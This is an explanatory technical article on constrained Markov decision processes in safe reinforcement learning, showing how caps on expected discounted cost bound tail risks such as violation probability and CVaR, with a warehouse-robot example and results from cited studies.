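# Tail-Risk Guarantees from Limits on Expected Discounted Cost in Sequential Decisions

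## What does a limit on expected discounted cost require?

A limit on expected discounted cost is a safety rule for a decision-maker that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The designer assigns a number, the cost, to each undesirable event that can occur at a step. The costs are added up over a whole run, with later ones weighted less, and the average of this sum over all possible runs, weighted by their probability, must stay at or below a fixed cap. The rule is used mainly in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error under safety constraints. Researchers apply it to robots, vehicles and, more recently, the training of language models. The average can stay low even when a few runs go very badly, so it is not obvious how well the cap protects against rare disasters.

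### The model and the cap

*Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (2024) uses a toy example in which a robot fetches goods in a warehouse and carries them to a home base. The robot's *state* is its location and whether it is holding an object. At each step the robot takes an *action*, such as collecting an object or moving to the next aisle, and a new state follows. In the toy example, the state and action determine the next state. In a real warehouse, a wet floor or a passing forklift makes the next state partly random, and the *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possibility. A *reward* at each step measures what the designer wants more of, such as collected goods, and a *cost* measures harm, such as a scraped shelf or a blocked aisle. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It may be random, such as turning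 left at a junction with probability 0.7 and right otherwise.

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The *cost return* of one episode, meaning one complete run, is

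$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t .$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the cost return this way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 adds 1 to $C$ at step 0 but only 0.37 at step 100. If no step can cost more than 1, $C$ cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

A *constrained MDP* (CMDP) adds the cap. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d ,$$

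where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $d$ is the cap. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. The others include a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and an *almost-sure constraint*, under which $C$ itself must stay within the limit with probability 1.

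Multiplying $d$ by $1-\gamma$ turns the limit on the discounted sum into a limit on the weighted average cost per step, which is easier to judge. A cap of $d = 1$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ allows an average of 0.01 per step. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the robot may spend up to one per cent of its discount-weighted time in unsafe states.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate cumulative limits with an electric car, whose energy use must stay within the battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. A cap on mean energy use may not ensure what the driver wants, because a car that uses 90% of its battery on the average trip satisfies the cap but may still run flat on some trips.

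### Why the mean?

Later papers cite Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for this formulation. Routledge, the publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one chapter covers flow and service control in a queue. Accidents were not the book's main subject. A cap on mean delay is a natural requirement for a network because it carries many packets, and the slow ones average out against the fast ones. Safe reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics but applies the cap to collisions instead of delays.

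The mathematics explains much of the appeal. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the mean cost splits into one term for each pair of state and action: the cost of taking that action in that state, times how often the policy takes it there. Let

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

be that frequency, with later visits discounted. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, call it the occupation measure. Then

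$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

and the expected reward has the same form. The frequencies that some policy can achieve are those that satisfy a set of linear balance equations (roughly, the flow into each state equals the flow out). With finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, the whole constrained problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves.

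Another approach uses a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a penalty on each unit of expected cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$ because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, the two value functions add when reward and cost share a discount factor. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, developed this approach and the corresponding dual linear program for total expected cost, which includes discounted cost as a special case. He showed that under stated conditions there is no duality gap, meaning that penalizing cost at the right rate gives the same best value as imposing the cap.

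The mean cost averages over the state in which the episode starts, the policy's own randomness, and the randomness of the environment, and the cap applies only to this overall mean. Suppose that the robot begins one shift in a hundred at a crowded loading dock, where its mean cost is 50, and begins all its other shifts elsewhere, with a mean cost of 0.5. The overall mean is $0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.995$. That satisfies a cap of 1, though people at the dock face a mean cost fifty times the cap whenever a shift starts there. A policy can produce the same kind of average by choosing at random between a harmless plan and a ruinous one. The expectation does not account for errors in the designer's estimate of the transition probabilities.

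### Two readings of the discount factor

On one reading, $\gamma$ expresses how much the designer cares about timing. Later costs count less, as later payments do in finance.

On the other reading, $\gamma$ is the probability that the process continues after each step, whatever the robot does, and all costs count in full until it stops. The process reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the mean of the undiscounted total equals the mean of the discounted sum. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and credit the observation to Derman (1970). *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the expected stopping time is of the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$; at $\gamma = 0.99$, the mean is 100 steps.

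That is short for a machine. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one time step per hour and a 70% chance of reaching an age of 20 years. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so $\gamma$ is roughly 0.999998. Interpreting $\gamma$ as a survival probability also requires that stopping be independent of what happens in the process. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a fixed $\gamma$ may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. A warehouse where a collision ends the shift would be an example.

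For rare outcomes, it matters more that the equivalence holds only in expectation, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues say. Consider a robot that incurs a cost of 0.01 at every step. Its discounted cost is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ in every episode. Under random stopping, its plain total is 0.01 times the number of steps before the end. The mean is again 1, but the total varies between episodes. It exceeds 3 whenever the process runs for more than 300 steps, which happens in $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, of episodes. The plain total also has no upper limit, whereas a discounted sum cannot exceed 100. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that the gap between the two readings can be arbitrarily large for risk-averse objectives, and they call it inappropriate to model random termination by a discount factor in such problems.

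So anyone making a claim about the tail of the cost has to say which total they mean. Here $C$ is the discounted sum, which becomes the undiscounted total when $\gamma = 1$. Chow and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ when they limit the probability of a large cost because, they argue, future threats are often as important as present ones in many engineering applications.

### Two policies with the same mean

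Under the *steady policy*, the robot incurs a cost of 0.01 at every step, perhaps because it takes an aisle so narrow that it brushes the shelves all day. Its cost return is always 1.

Under the *gambling policy*, the robot takes a shortcut down a ramp at the start of the shift. With probability 0.01, it falls immediately and lies across the main aisle permanently, at a cost of 1 in every step including the first, so $C = 100$. With probability 0.99, it gets down safely and never incurs a cost, so $C = 0$. The mean cost is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0 = 1$.

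With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 1$, both policies satisfy the expected-cost limit exactly, so the CMDP ranks the gambling policy higher if the shortcut brings in even slightly more reward. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the general criticism that a limit on the mean lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with a large number of safe runs.

Distinguishing the two policies requires quantities that describe the upper tail of the distribution of $C$. The simplest is the *violation probability*, $\mathbb{P}(C > \ell)$, where $\ell$ is a threshold the designer considers severe. (In some problems, a violation instead means entering an unsafe state.) A *chance constraint* requires this probability to be at most some small $\varepsilon$.

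For a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, the *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the smallest level that $C$ exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The VaR is at most $\ell$ exactly when the violation probability at $\ell$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which is why Chow and colleagues call a limit on VaR a "chance constraint".

Neither number depends on how far past the threshold the worst episodes go. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) does. It is the mean of $C$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, and it has the formula

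$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) use CVaR as the basis of a method for reducing the risk of high losses in investment portfolios. They list mean shortfall and tail VaR among CVaR's other names. Chow and colleagues index both measures by a confidence level, so their level of 0.95 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.05$ here.

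| | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $C$ | 1 | 1 |
| Largest $C$ that occurs | 1 | 100 |
| Probability that $C$ exceeds 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| VaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 1 | 100 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gambling policy has the better score in the VaR row because it falls in only one per cent of episodes, and VaR at this level does not depend on how high costs are in the worst five per cent. Its CVaR is 20 because CVaR is the average cost over that worst five per cent, which consists of the one per cent of episodes with a cost of 100 and another four per cent with a cost of 0.

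The probability of exceeding a cost threshold and the severity of the cost thus do not determine each other. If the fallen robot blocked only a side aisle, at 0.1 per step, a fall would cost 10 instead of 100, but the probability of exceeding a threshold of 5 would still be 0.01. Policies with the same mean cost and CVaR can also differ in how often they exceed a threshold. A policy that costs 20 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest has the same mean (1) and the same CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ (20) as the gambling policy. Yet it exceeds a threshold of 10 five times as often, and it never exceeds a threshold of 50, which the gambling policy exceeds in 1% of episodes.

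Trained systems show the same gap between mean and tail. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran policies from five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, with a cap of 25 on the undiscounted total cost of an episode. One of the algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization, averaged a cost of 19 on the simplest task, within the cap, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. This evidence is less clean than the ramp example because the figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The other four algorithms exceeded the cap even on average, so their heavy tails don't show what can happen when the cap is met.

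One reason not to constrain the tail directly is that the violation probability and CVaR do not split into one term per step as the mean does. Whether a cost of 1 at step 50 pushes the total past $\ell$ depends on the cost the robot has already accumulated, which a state made up of location and load does not record. The best policy for a VaR or CVaR objective therefore generally has to depend on the history of the episode, as Su and colleagues note, while for the mean a rule that uses only the current state is enough.

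## How likely and how severe can extreme outcomes be under such a limit?

If costs are never negative, a cap on the mean cost also limits the tail, but only loosely. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, write that a CMDP only keeps the average cost below a threshold and gives no guarantee on the tail. That is slightly too strong for their own set-up, in which every cost lies between 0 and 1, because a two-line argument bounds the probability of a large total cost and a similar one bounds the CVaR.

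### How often can the total be large?

Suppose that $C$ is never negative, and pick a threshold $\ell > 0$. Write $\mathbf{1}\{C \ge \ell\}$ for the number that is 1 in episodes costing at least $\ell$ and 0 in all others. Then in every episode

$$\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \ge \ell\} \;\le\; C .$$

Taking the mean of both sides gives $\ell\,\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \le \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, and therefore

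$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{d}{\ell} .$$

This is *Markov's inequality*. With $d = 1$, at most 10% of episodes can cost 10 or more, and at most 1% can cost 100 or more. The argument doesn't depend on the robot, the policy or the discount factor, so it also holds for undiscounted totals.

For thresholds at or below $d$, the bound is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. For example, a policy that costs 1.01 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean cost of 0.9999, which satisfies a cap of 1 on the mean even though most episodes exceed 1.

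The gambling policy attains the bound at $\ell = 100$ because its return reaches 100 with probability exactly 0.01. At $\ell = 10$ its probability is still only 0.01, while the bound is 0.1. A policy under which the robot falls in a tenth of its shifts and blocks only a side aisle, at a cost of 0.1 per step, does attain the bound at $\ell = 10$. Its return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is again 1. In general, a policy attains the bound at $\ell$ only if its mean is $d$ and every episode costs either 0 or exactly $\ell$, because any other cost adds to the mean without making $C \ge \ell$ more likely.

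It follows that no policy can attain the bound at two thresholds at once. For a non-negative $C$, the mean equals the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \int_0^\infty \mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell)\, d\ell .$$

A policy that met the Markov bound exactly at every threshold up to 100 would have an expected cost of $1 + \ln 100$, or about 5.6, when the cap allows 1. So the 10% chance of a cost of at least 10 and the 1% chance of a cost of at least 100 are the worst cases of two different policies.

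### How bad can the worst episodes be?

Split the episodes into the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ and the rest, and let $B$ be the mean cost over the rest. The overall mean is the weighted average of the two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) + (1-\varepsilon)\,B .$$

Since $B$ cannot be negative, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d$. The CVaR is also an average of returns, so it cannot exceed the largest possible return. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, then

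$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \;\le\; \min\Big\{\frac{d}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big\} .$$

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) state the $d/\varepsilon$ part in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. They also identify the worst case, in which the return is $d/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise.

For the robot, with $d = 1$ and a largest return of 100, the bound is 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the ratio $d/\varepsilon$ is 1,000, but the bound stays at 100 because no return can be larger. The gambling policy's CVaR equals the bound at every $\varepsilon$, so no policy that satisfies the cap has a worse tail by this measure.

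The steady policy has a CVaR of 1 at every $\varepsilon$. This is the lowest possible value for a policy with mean 1, because the average cost of the worst episodes cannot be below the average cost of all episodes. From the mean alone, we can therefore conclude only that the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is between 1 and 20. Narrowing this range requires another fact about $C$, such as its variance.

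### Probability times severity

Markov's inequality is easier to interpret when written as $\ell \times \mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \le d$. The cap limits the product of probability and severity, so an outcome ten times as bad only has to be ten times as rare. If costs have no upper limit, a mean of 1 allows a loss of a million with probability one in a million.

The warehouse robot cannot incur a cost of a million, since its costs are capped at 1 per step. But the cap applies to the assigned costs, and the actual harm may have no such limit. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to both a blocked aisle and a crushed foot, the bounds on $C$ still hold, but they limit injuries only to the extent that the assigned costs reflect them.

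The probability of the worst possible return is at most $d(1-\gamma)/c_{\max}$, which is the permitted average cost per step divided by the largest cost per step. For the robot, this bound is 1%. A longer horizon does not change the bound if the designer keeps the same allowance per step. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ and an average of 0.01 per step, the cap becomes 100 and the largest return becomes 10,000. The robot may still reach that maximum in 1% of episodes.

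These probabilities are all for a single episode. Over 100 independent shifts, a robot that follows the gambling policy falls at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

Some papers prove that a learned policy meets the cap "with high probability", which is easy to mistake for a tail guarantee. In the safety theorem of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability is over the learning process. Except with a probability of at most $2\delta$, all the policies the learner runs have a mean cost of at most $d$. The paper notes that this does not guarantee that each run costs at most $d$, so learning can succeed in this sense and still produce the gambling policy. If costs are non-negative, the chance that a new episode of a given learned policy costs at least $\ell$ is at most $2\delta + d/\ell$, where $2\delta$ covers failed learning and $d/\ell$ covers costly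 episodes of a policy that meets the cap. With $\delta = 0.01$, $d = 1$ and $\ell = 100$, this bound is 3%.

### Costs that can be negative

The proof of Markov's inequality fails if $C$ can be negative, because $\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \ge \ell\} \le C$ is false in any episode with a negative total. For example, an electric car's total energy use can be negative on a downhill trip because braking recovers energy. Chow and colleagues allow constraint costs of either sign in their general model.

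Suppose the designer gives the robot credit of up to 10 per episode for clearing debris. This credit can offset the cost of falls. If the robot earns the full 10 in 90% of episodes and falls on the ramp in the other 10%, its mean cost is $0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. This meets the same cap as before, but the robot falls ten times as often.

A bound survives if the return has a floor. If $C$ is never below $-m$, then $C + m$ is never negative, and applying Markov's inequality to it gives

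$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{d + m}{\ell + m} .$$

For $m = 10$ and $\ell = 100$ the bound is $11/110$, or 10%, which the debris-clearing robot attains. If every step can cost anything between $-1$ and $1$, the floor at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $-100$, and the bound rises to $101/200$. A cap of 1 then allows the worst possible return in just over half of all episodes. As $m$ grows without limit the bound approaches 1, so without a floor, a limit on the mean gives no protection.

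The bound on CVaR weakens in the same way, becoming $(d+m)/\varepsilon - m$, which is 210 for $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The robot's returns cannot exceed 100, so the cap gives no further guarantee on CVaR.

The bound $d/\ell$ requires the total discounted cost $C$ to be nonnegative, but individual costs can be negative. A refund that only cancels an earlier charge cannot make $C$ negative, and with discounting it cancels slightly less than the charge. Where credits can exceed charges, the designer can cap the discounted sum of the positive costs alone. That sum is never negative and never smaller than $C$, so the original bound applies again. However, the robot can then no longer use credits to offset its costs.

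### Choosing the cap to meet a probability target

Markov's inequality suggests a crude way to get a tail guarantee out of an ordinary CMDP. To make sure that $C$ reaches $\ell$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, set

$$d = \varepsilon\,\ell .$$

The rule needs no new algorithm, and its guarantee holds for every distribution of non-negative costs. But it also forbids policies that never cause an extreme cost. For $\ell = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it requires $d = 0.01$. The steady policy has a mean cost of 1, a hundred times this limit, although its cost never comes near 10. To comply, the robot would have to brush the shelves at a hundredth of its present rate.

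More generally, a policy whose return is the same in every episode is safe up to a return of $\ell$, but it fails the rule above $\varepsilon\ell$. The rule therefore shrinks the allowance for routine costs by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ (1,000 here). Credits make the rule almost absurdly strict. If the robot can earn up to 10, the same target requires $d = -9.98$, so the robot would have to collect nearly the full credit on average.

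In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) measured how much return this rule loses on a small simulated power grid with one battery. The controller charges, discharges or idles the battery, and the cost is the severity of overloads on the transmission lines. Their target was a violation probability of at most 0.15 at a threshold of 0.3, so the rule gives $d = 0.045$. With the true transition probabilities known, the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.46376. The rule excluded that policy, and the best remaining return was 4.45525, about 0.2% lower, even when random choice among policies was allowed.

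That is a small loss, but the tolerance of 0.15 is generous because it cuts the allowance for routine costs by a factor of about seven, rather than a thousand. The loss also depends on how much a controller gains from routine costs, and one battery problem is little evidence of that. The difference was larger when the transition probabilities had to be learned. Lu and Yi compared two learners, each of which accepted a policy only if a pessimistic estimate met its limit. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the learner that checked the violation probability directly found the best policy in all 60 trials, while the one that used the rule returned no policy at any sample size tested, up to 10,000. The margin for estimation error was probably too large to fit under so small a cap.

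### Which limits imply which

The rule $d = \varepsilon\ell$ delivers more than the probability target. By the bound $d/\varepsilon$, it also keeps the CVaR at or below $\ell$. A CVaR limit in turn implies the chance constraint, because the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ cannot be lower than the VaR, the level at which that fraction begins. For non-negative costs, then,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \varepsilon\ell \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon .$$

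Neither implication holds in reverse. The steady policy meets the CVaR limit for $\ell = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ but not the mean limit of 0.01. The gambling policy's cost exceeds 10 with probability 0.01, so it meets the chance constraint at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but its CVaR at that level is 100, above the limit of 10.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, explain why CVaR sits in the middle. Applied to the cost return, their construction gives, for any $t > 0$,

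$$\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \ell + t,\, 0)\big] ,$$

because the maximum exceeds $t$ whenever $C > \ell$ and is never negative. Setting $t = \ell$ gives Markov's inequality back. A smaller $t$ leaves out the episodes that cost less than $\ell - t$, so routine costs stop counting. If the designer picks the best $t$ and requires the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$, the requirement becomes $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \ell$. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, derives the same condition from what it calls the Markov bound. Nemirovski and Shapiro also show that replacing the maximum with any other function from a broad convex class cannot make the bound tighter.

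At $\ell = 10$, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 10% for both of the robot's policies. With $t = 9$, the bound for the steady policy drops to 0, which is the true probability. For the gambling policy, the best choice is $t = 10$, and the bound stays at 10% even though the true probability is 1%. So CVaR removes the penalty on routine costs but still overstates how often a rare, very large loss occurs.

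When all three limits use the same number, a CVaR limit is the strongest. It implies the chance constraint and, because CVaR is never below the mean, the mean limit. A chance constraint implies neither of the others. Suppose a robot's cost is 10 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the rest. It meets a chance constraint that allows costs above 10 in 1% of episodes, but its mean cost is 10.9 and its CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 100. If costs had no upper bound, the mean and CVaR could be arbitrarily large while the chance constraint still held.

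The table gives the worst that each limit permits when returns lie between 0 and 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Limit imposed | Highest mean | Highest probability of exceeding 10 | Highest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 10 | 10 | just under 1 | 100 |
| Probability of exceeding 10 at most 0.01 | 10.9 | 0.01 | 100 |
| CVaR at most 10 | 10 | just under 0.01 | 10 |
| Mean at most 0.1 (the rule $d = \varepsilon\ell$) | 0.1 | just under 0.01 | 10 |

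The bottom two rows differ only in the mean. They give the same bound on the probability of a cost of at least $L$, for every threshold $L$ above 10. Under the CVaR limit, episodes that cost at least $L$ all fall within the worst 1%, whose average is at most 10, so the probability of such an episode is at most $0.01 \times 10 / L$. Markov's inequality with a mean of 0.1 gives the same bound.

Keswani and colleagues set a mean limit and a CVaR limit at the same number $\beta$ and correctly conclude that the CVaR limit gives the stronger tail guarantee. With perfect estimates, it keeps CVaR at or below $\beta$, while the mean limit only guarantees a CVaR of at most $\beta/\varepsilon$. But a designer can get the same guarantee from a mean limit by lowering it to $\varepsilon\beta$. Compared with this lower mean limit, the CVaR limit allows up to $1/\varepsilon$ times as much routine cost. That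 factor is only 2 in their experiments, which set $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it is 1,000 and determines whether the steady robot may work at all.

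## When does an expected-cost limit bound the probability of a catastrophe?

The bounds so far concern the total cost of an episode, but many catastrophes are single events, such as a robot running into a person during a shift. An expected-cost limit can bound the probability that such an event ever happens if the designer sets the cost to 1 in every *unsafe state*, such as touching a person or lying across the main aisle, and to 0 everywhere else. The bound covers the whole episode if costs are not discounted. Discounting makes it weaken exponentially over time, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it can be useless after a few hundred steps.

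### Counting unsafe steps

Suppose that an episode runs from step 0 to step $T$, and let $N$ be the number of steps at which the state is unsafe. With this cost and no discounting, $N$ is the cost return. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound* or Boole's inequality. Here the events are "the state is unsafe at step $t$", so

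$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{P}(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[N] .$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is also at most $\varepsilon$. This follows from Markov's inequality, because an episode with any unsafe step has a cost of at least 1.

Wachi and colleagues take this proof from work by Ono and colleagues (2015) on robotic space exploration, and use it to help relate their seven types of constraint. Three types limit the mean of the total cost, the number of visits to unsafe states, or the cost at each step. One, the chance constraint, limits the probability of entering an unsafe state. The remaining three are almost-sure constraints on either the total cost or the cost of each step, with a threshold that is fixed or varies over time. A limit on the expected number of unsafe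 visits is a special case of a limit on expected total cost. With $\gamma = 1$, it is also a *conservative approximation* of the chance constraint, which means that every policy it allows satisfies the chance constraint.

The map also turns a limit on total cost into limits on single steps, by requiring each step's cost to be at most the remaining budget. For mean costs this is mostly a change of notation, because the mean remaining budget depends on the policy and the designer therefore cannot set the step limits in advance.

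Limiting the risk at each step is much weaker than limiting the sum of the risks over all steps. If a robot has a 1% chance of being in an unsafe state at every step, independently, it will almost certainly enter one during a shift of 1,000 steps. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, therefore define safety as staying in the safe set at all steps with high probability. They prove, again by the union bound, that a policy is safe in this sense if its average risk per step is at most $\varepsilon/(T+1)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, that limit is 1 in 100,000.

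They use the sum because a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has no straightforward way to optimise a policy against the probability itself. Each term has the form of an ordinary reward for being in a safe state, so standard learning algorithms can handle the sum.

### Why one failure can count many times

Under the gambling policy, a fallen robot stays in the aisle, so the expected number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step shift is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. The union bound then gives an upper limit of 10 on the probability of a fall, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

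The size of the error follows from splitting the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{P}(N \ge 1)\;\times\;\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1] .$$

The bound is the true probability of failure multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode. It is exact if every failure lasts one step and loosest if every failure lasts the whole episode. For example, a designer who wants the probability of a fall to be at most 1% might cap the expected number of unsafe steps per shift at 0.01. If a shift with a fall has 1,000 unsafe steps on average, this cap allows a fall in at most one shift in 100,000.

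Adding a flag to the state removes the error. The flag starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the robot first enters an unsafe state, and only that switch incurs the cost of 1. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the robot ever fails and 0 otherwise, so its mean is exactly the failure probability. The flag, a simple case of recording accumulated cost in the state, at most doubles the number of states. The chance constraint becomes an ordinary expected-cost limit, so the linear program and the Lagrange multiplier both work for it. Ending the episode at the first failure also corrects the count, but it ends the reward too, which can favor failure when the remaining reward would be negative.

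With the flag, no further cost is possible after the first failure, so the best policy from then on ignores safety. For example, once a robot has hit one person, hitting a second adds no cost. This follows from the chance constraint itself, which treats a shift with one collision and a shift with fifty as equally bad. If repeated or prolonged harm matters, it is arguably better to limit the plain count, even though the count is a poor estimate of the failure probability.

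### What the union bound costs in reward

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much reward a designer loses by using the count instead of the probability. They write the count as *average safety*, the expected fraction of steps in safe states. To guarantee a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$, average safety must be at least

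$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{T+1} .$$

This is the cap $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \varepsilon$ divided through by the number of steps. Let $R_{\text{avg}}$ be the best expected reward under this tightened limit and $R_{\text{prob}}$ the best under the chance constraint. Their theorem is

$$0 \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} - R_{\text{avg}} \;\le\; \lambda\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{T+1} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the tightened limit, the reward gained per unit of average safety given up.

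By the union bound, every policy that meets the tightened limit also meets the chance constraint, which gives the left inequality. For the right inequality, a policy that meets the chance constraint is safe at every step in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of episodes, so its average safety is at least $1-\varepsilon$ and its reward cannot exceed the best reward under the looser limit of $1-\varepsilon$. The two limits on average safety differ by $\varepsilon T/(T+1)$, and relaxing the tighter one raises the best reward by at most $\lambda$ per unit. The argument assumes that the class of policies can represent any rule from states to action probabilities. A neural network can do this only approximately, which adds an error to the bound.

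In the warehouse ramp example, the gap is as large as the theorem allows. Suppose the shortcut adds an average reward of $G$ per shift, falls included, and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with 1,000 steps. Under the chance constraint, the robot can take the shortcut every time, gaining $G$ per shift. The shortcut lowers average safety by 0.01, but the tightened limit permits a drop of only 0.00001, so under that limit the robot can take the shortcut in one shift in a thousand and loses 99.9% of the extra reward. The multiplier is $G/0.01 = 100G$, so the theorem's bound is $100G \times 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.999G$, which equals the lost reward.

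Chen and colleagues point out that for long episodes the bound is close to $\lambda\varepsilon$, which suggests that the gap closes as the safety requirement becomes stricter. They caution that $\lambda$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and can grow when the limit becomes harder to meet. The episode length also affects $\lambda$. One unit of average safety corresponds to $T+1$ unsafe steps, so with a fixed penalty per unsafe step, the bound grows in proportion to $T$.

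To avoid the loss, a learner has to work with the failure probability directly. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient of the probability that a whole episode stays safe, which gives the direction in which to adjust the policy to raise that probability. In a first version, the learner reinforces all actions of an episode if every step was safe and learns nothing about safety from the other episodes. An improved version weights each action by the product of two numbers. The first is the failure flag reversed, so it is 1 if the episode has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. The second is an estimate of the probability of staying safe from then on. With these weights, the learner also uses the steps before a failure.

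They tested both versions in simulation. In Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, they required the speed to stay below 0.9 throughout an episode with probability 95%. Averaged over ten training runs with 200 test landings each, the first version kept to the speed limit in 93.3% of landings and the improved version in 95.3%. They also ran two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmarks for safe learning. The table compares the improved version with learners that had either no limit or a limit on cumulative cost.

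| | No limit | Limit on cumulative cost | Limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| PointGoal1, safety | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| PointGoal1, reward | 14.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| CarGoal1, safety | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| CarGoal1, reward | 17.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 |

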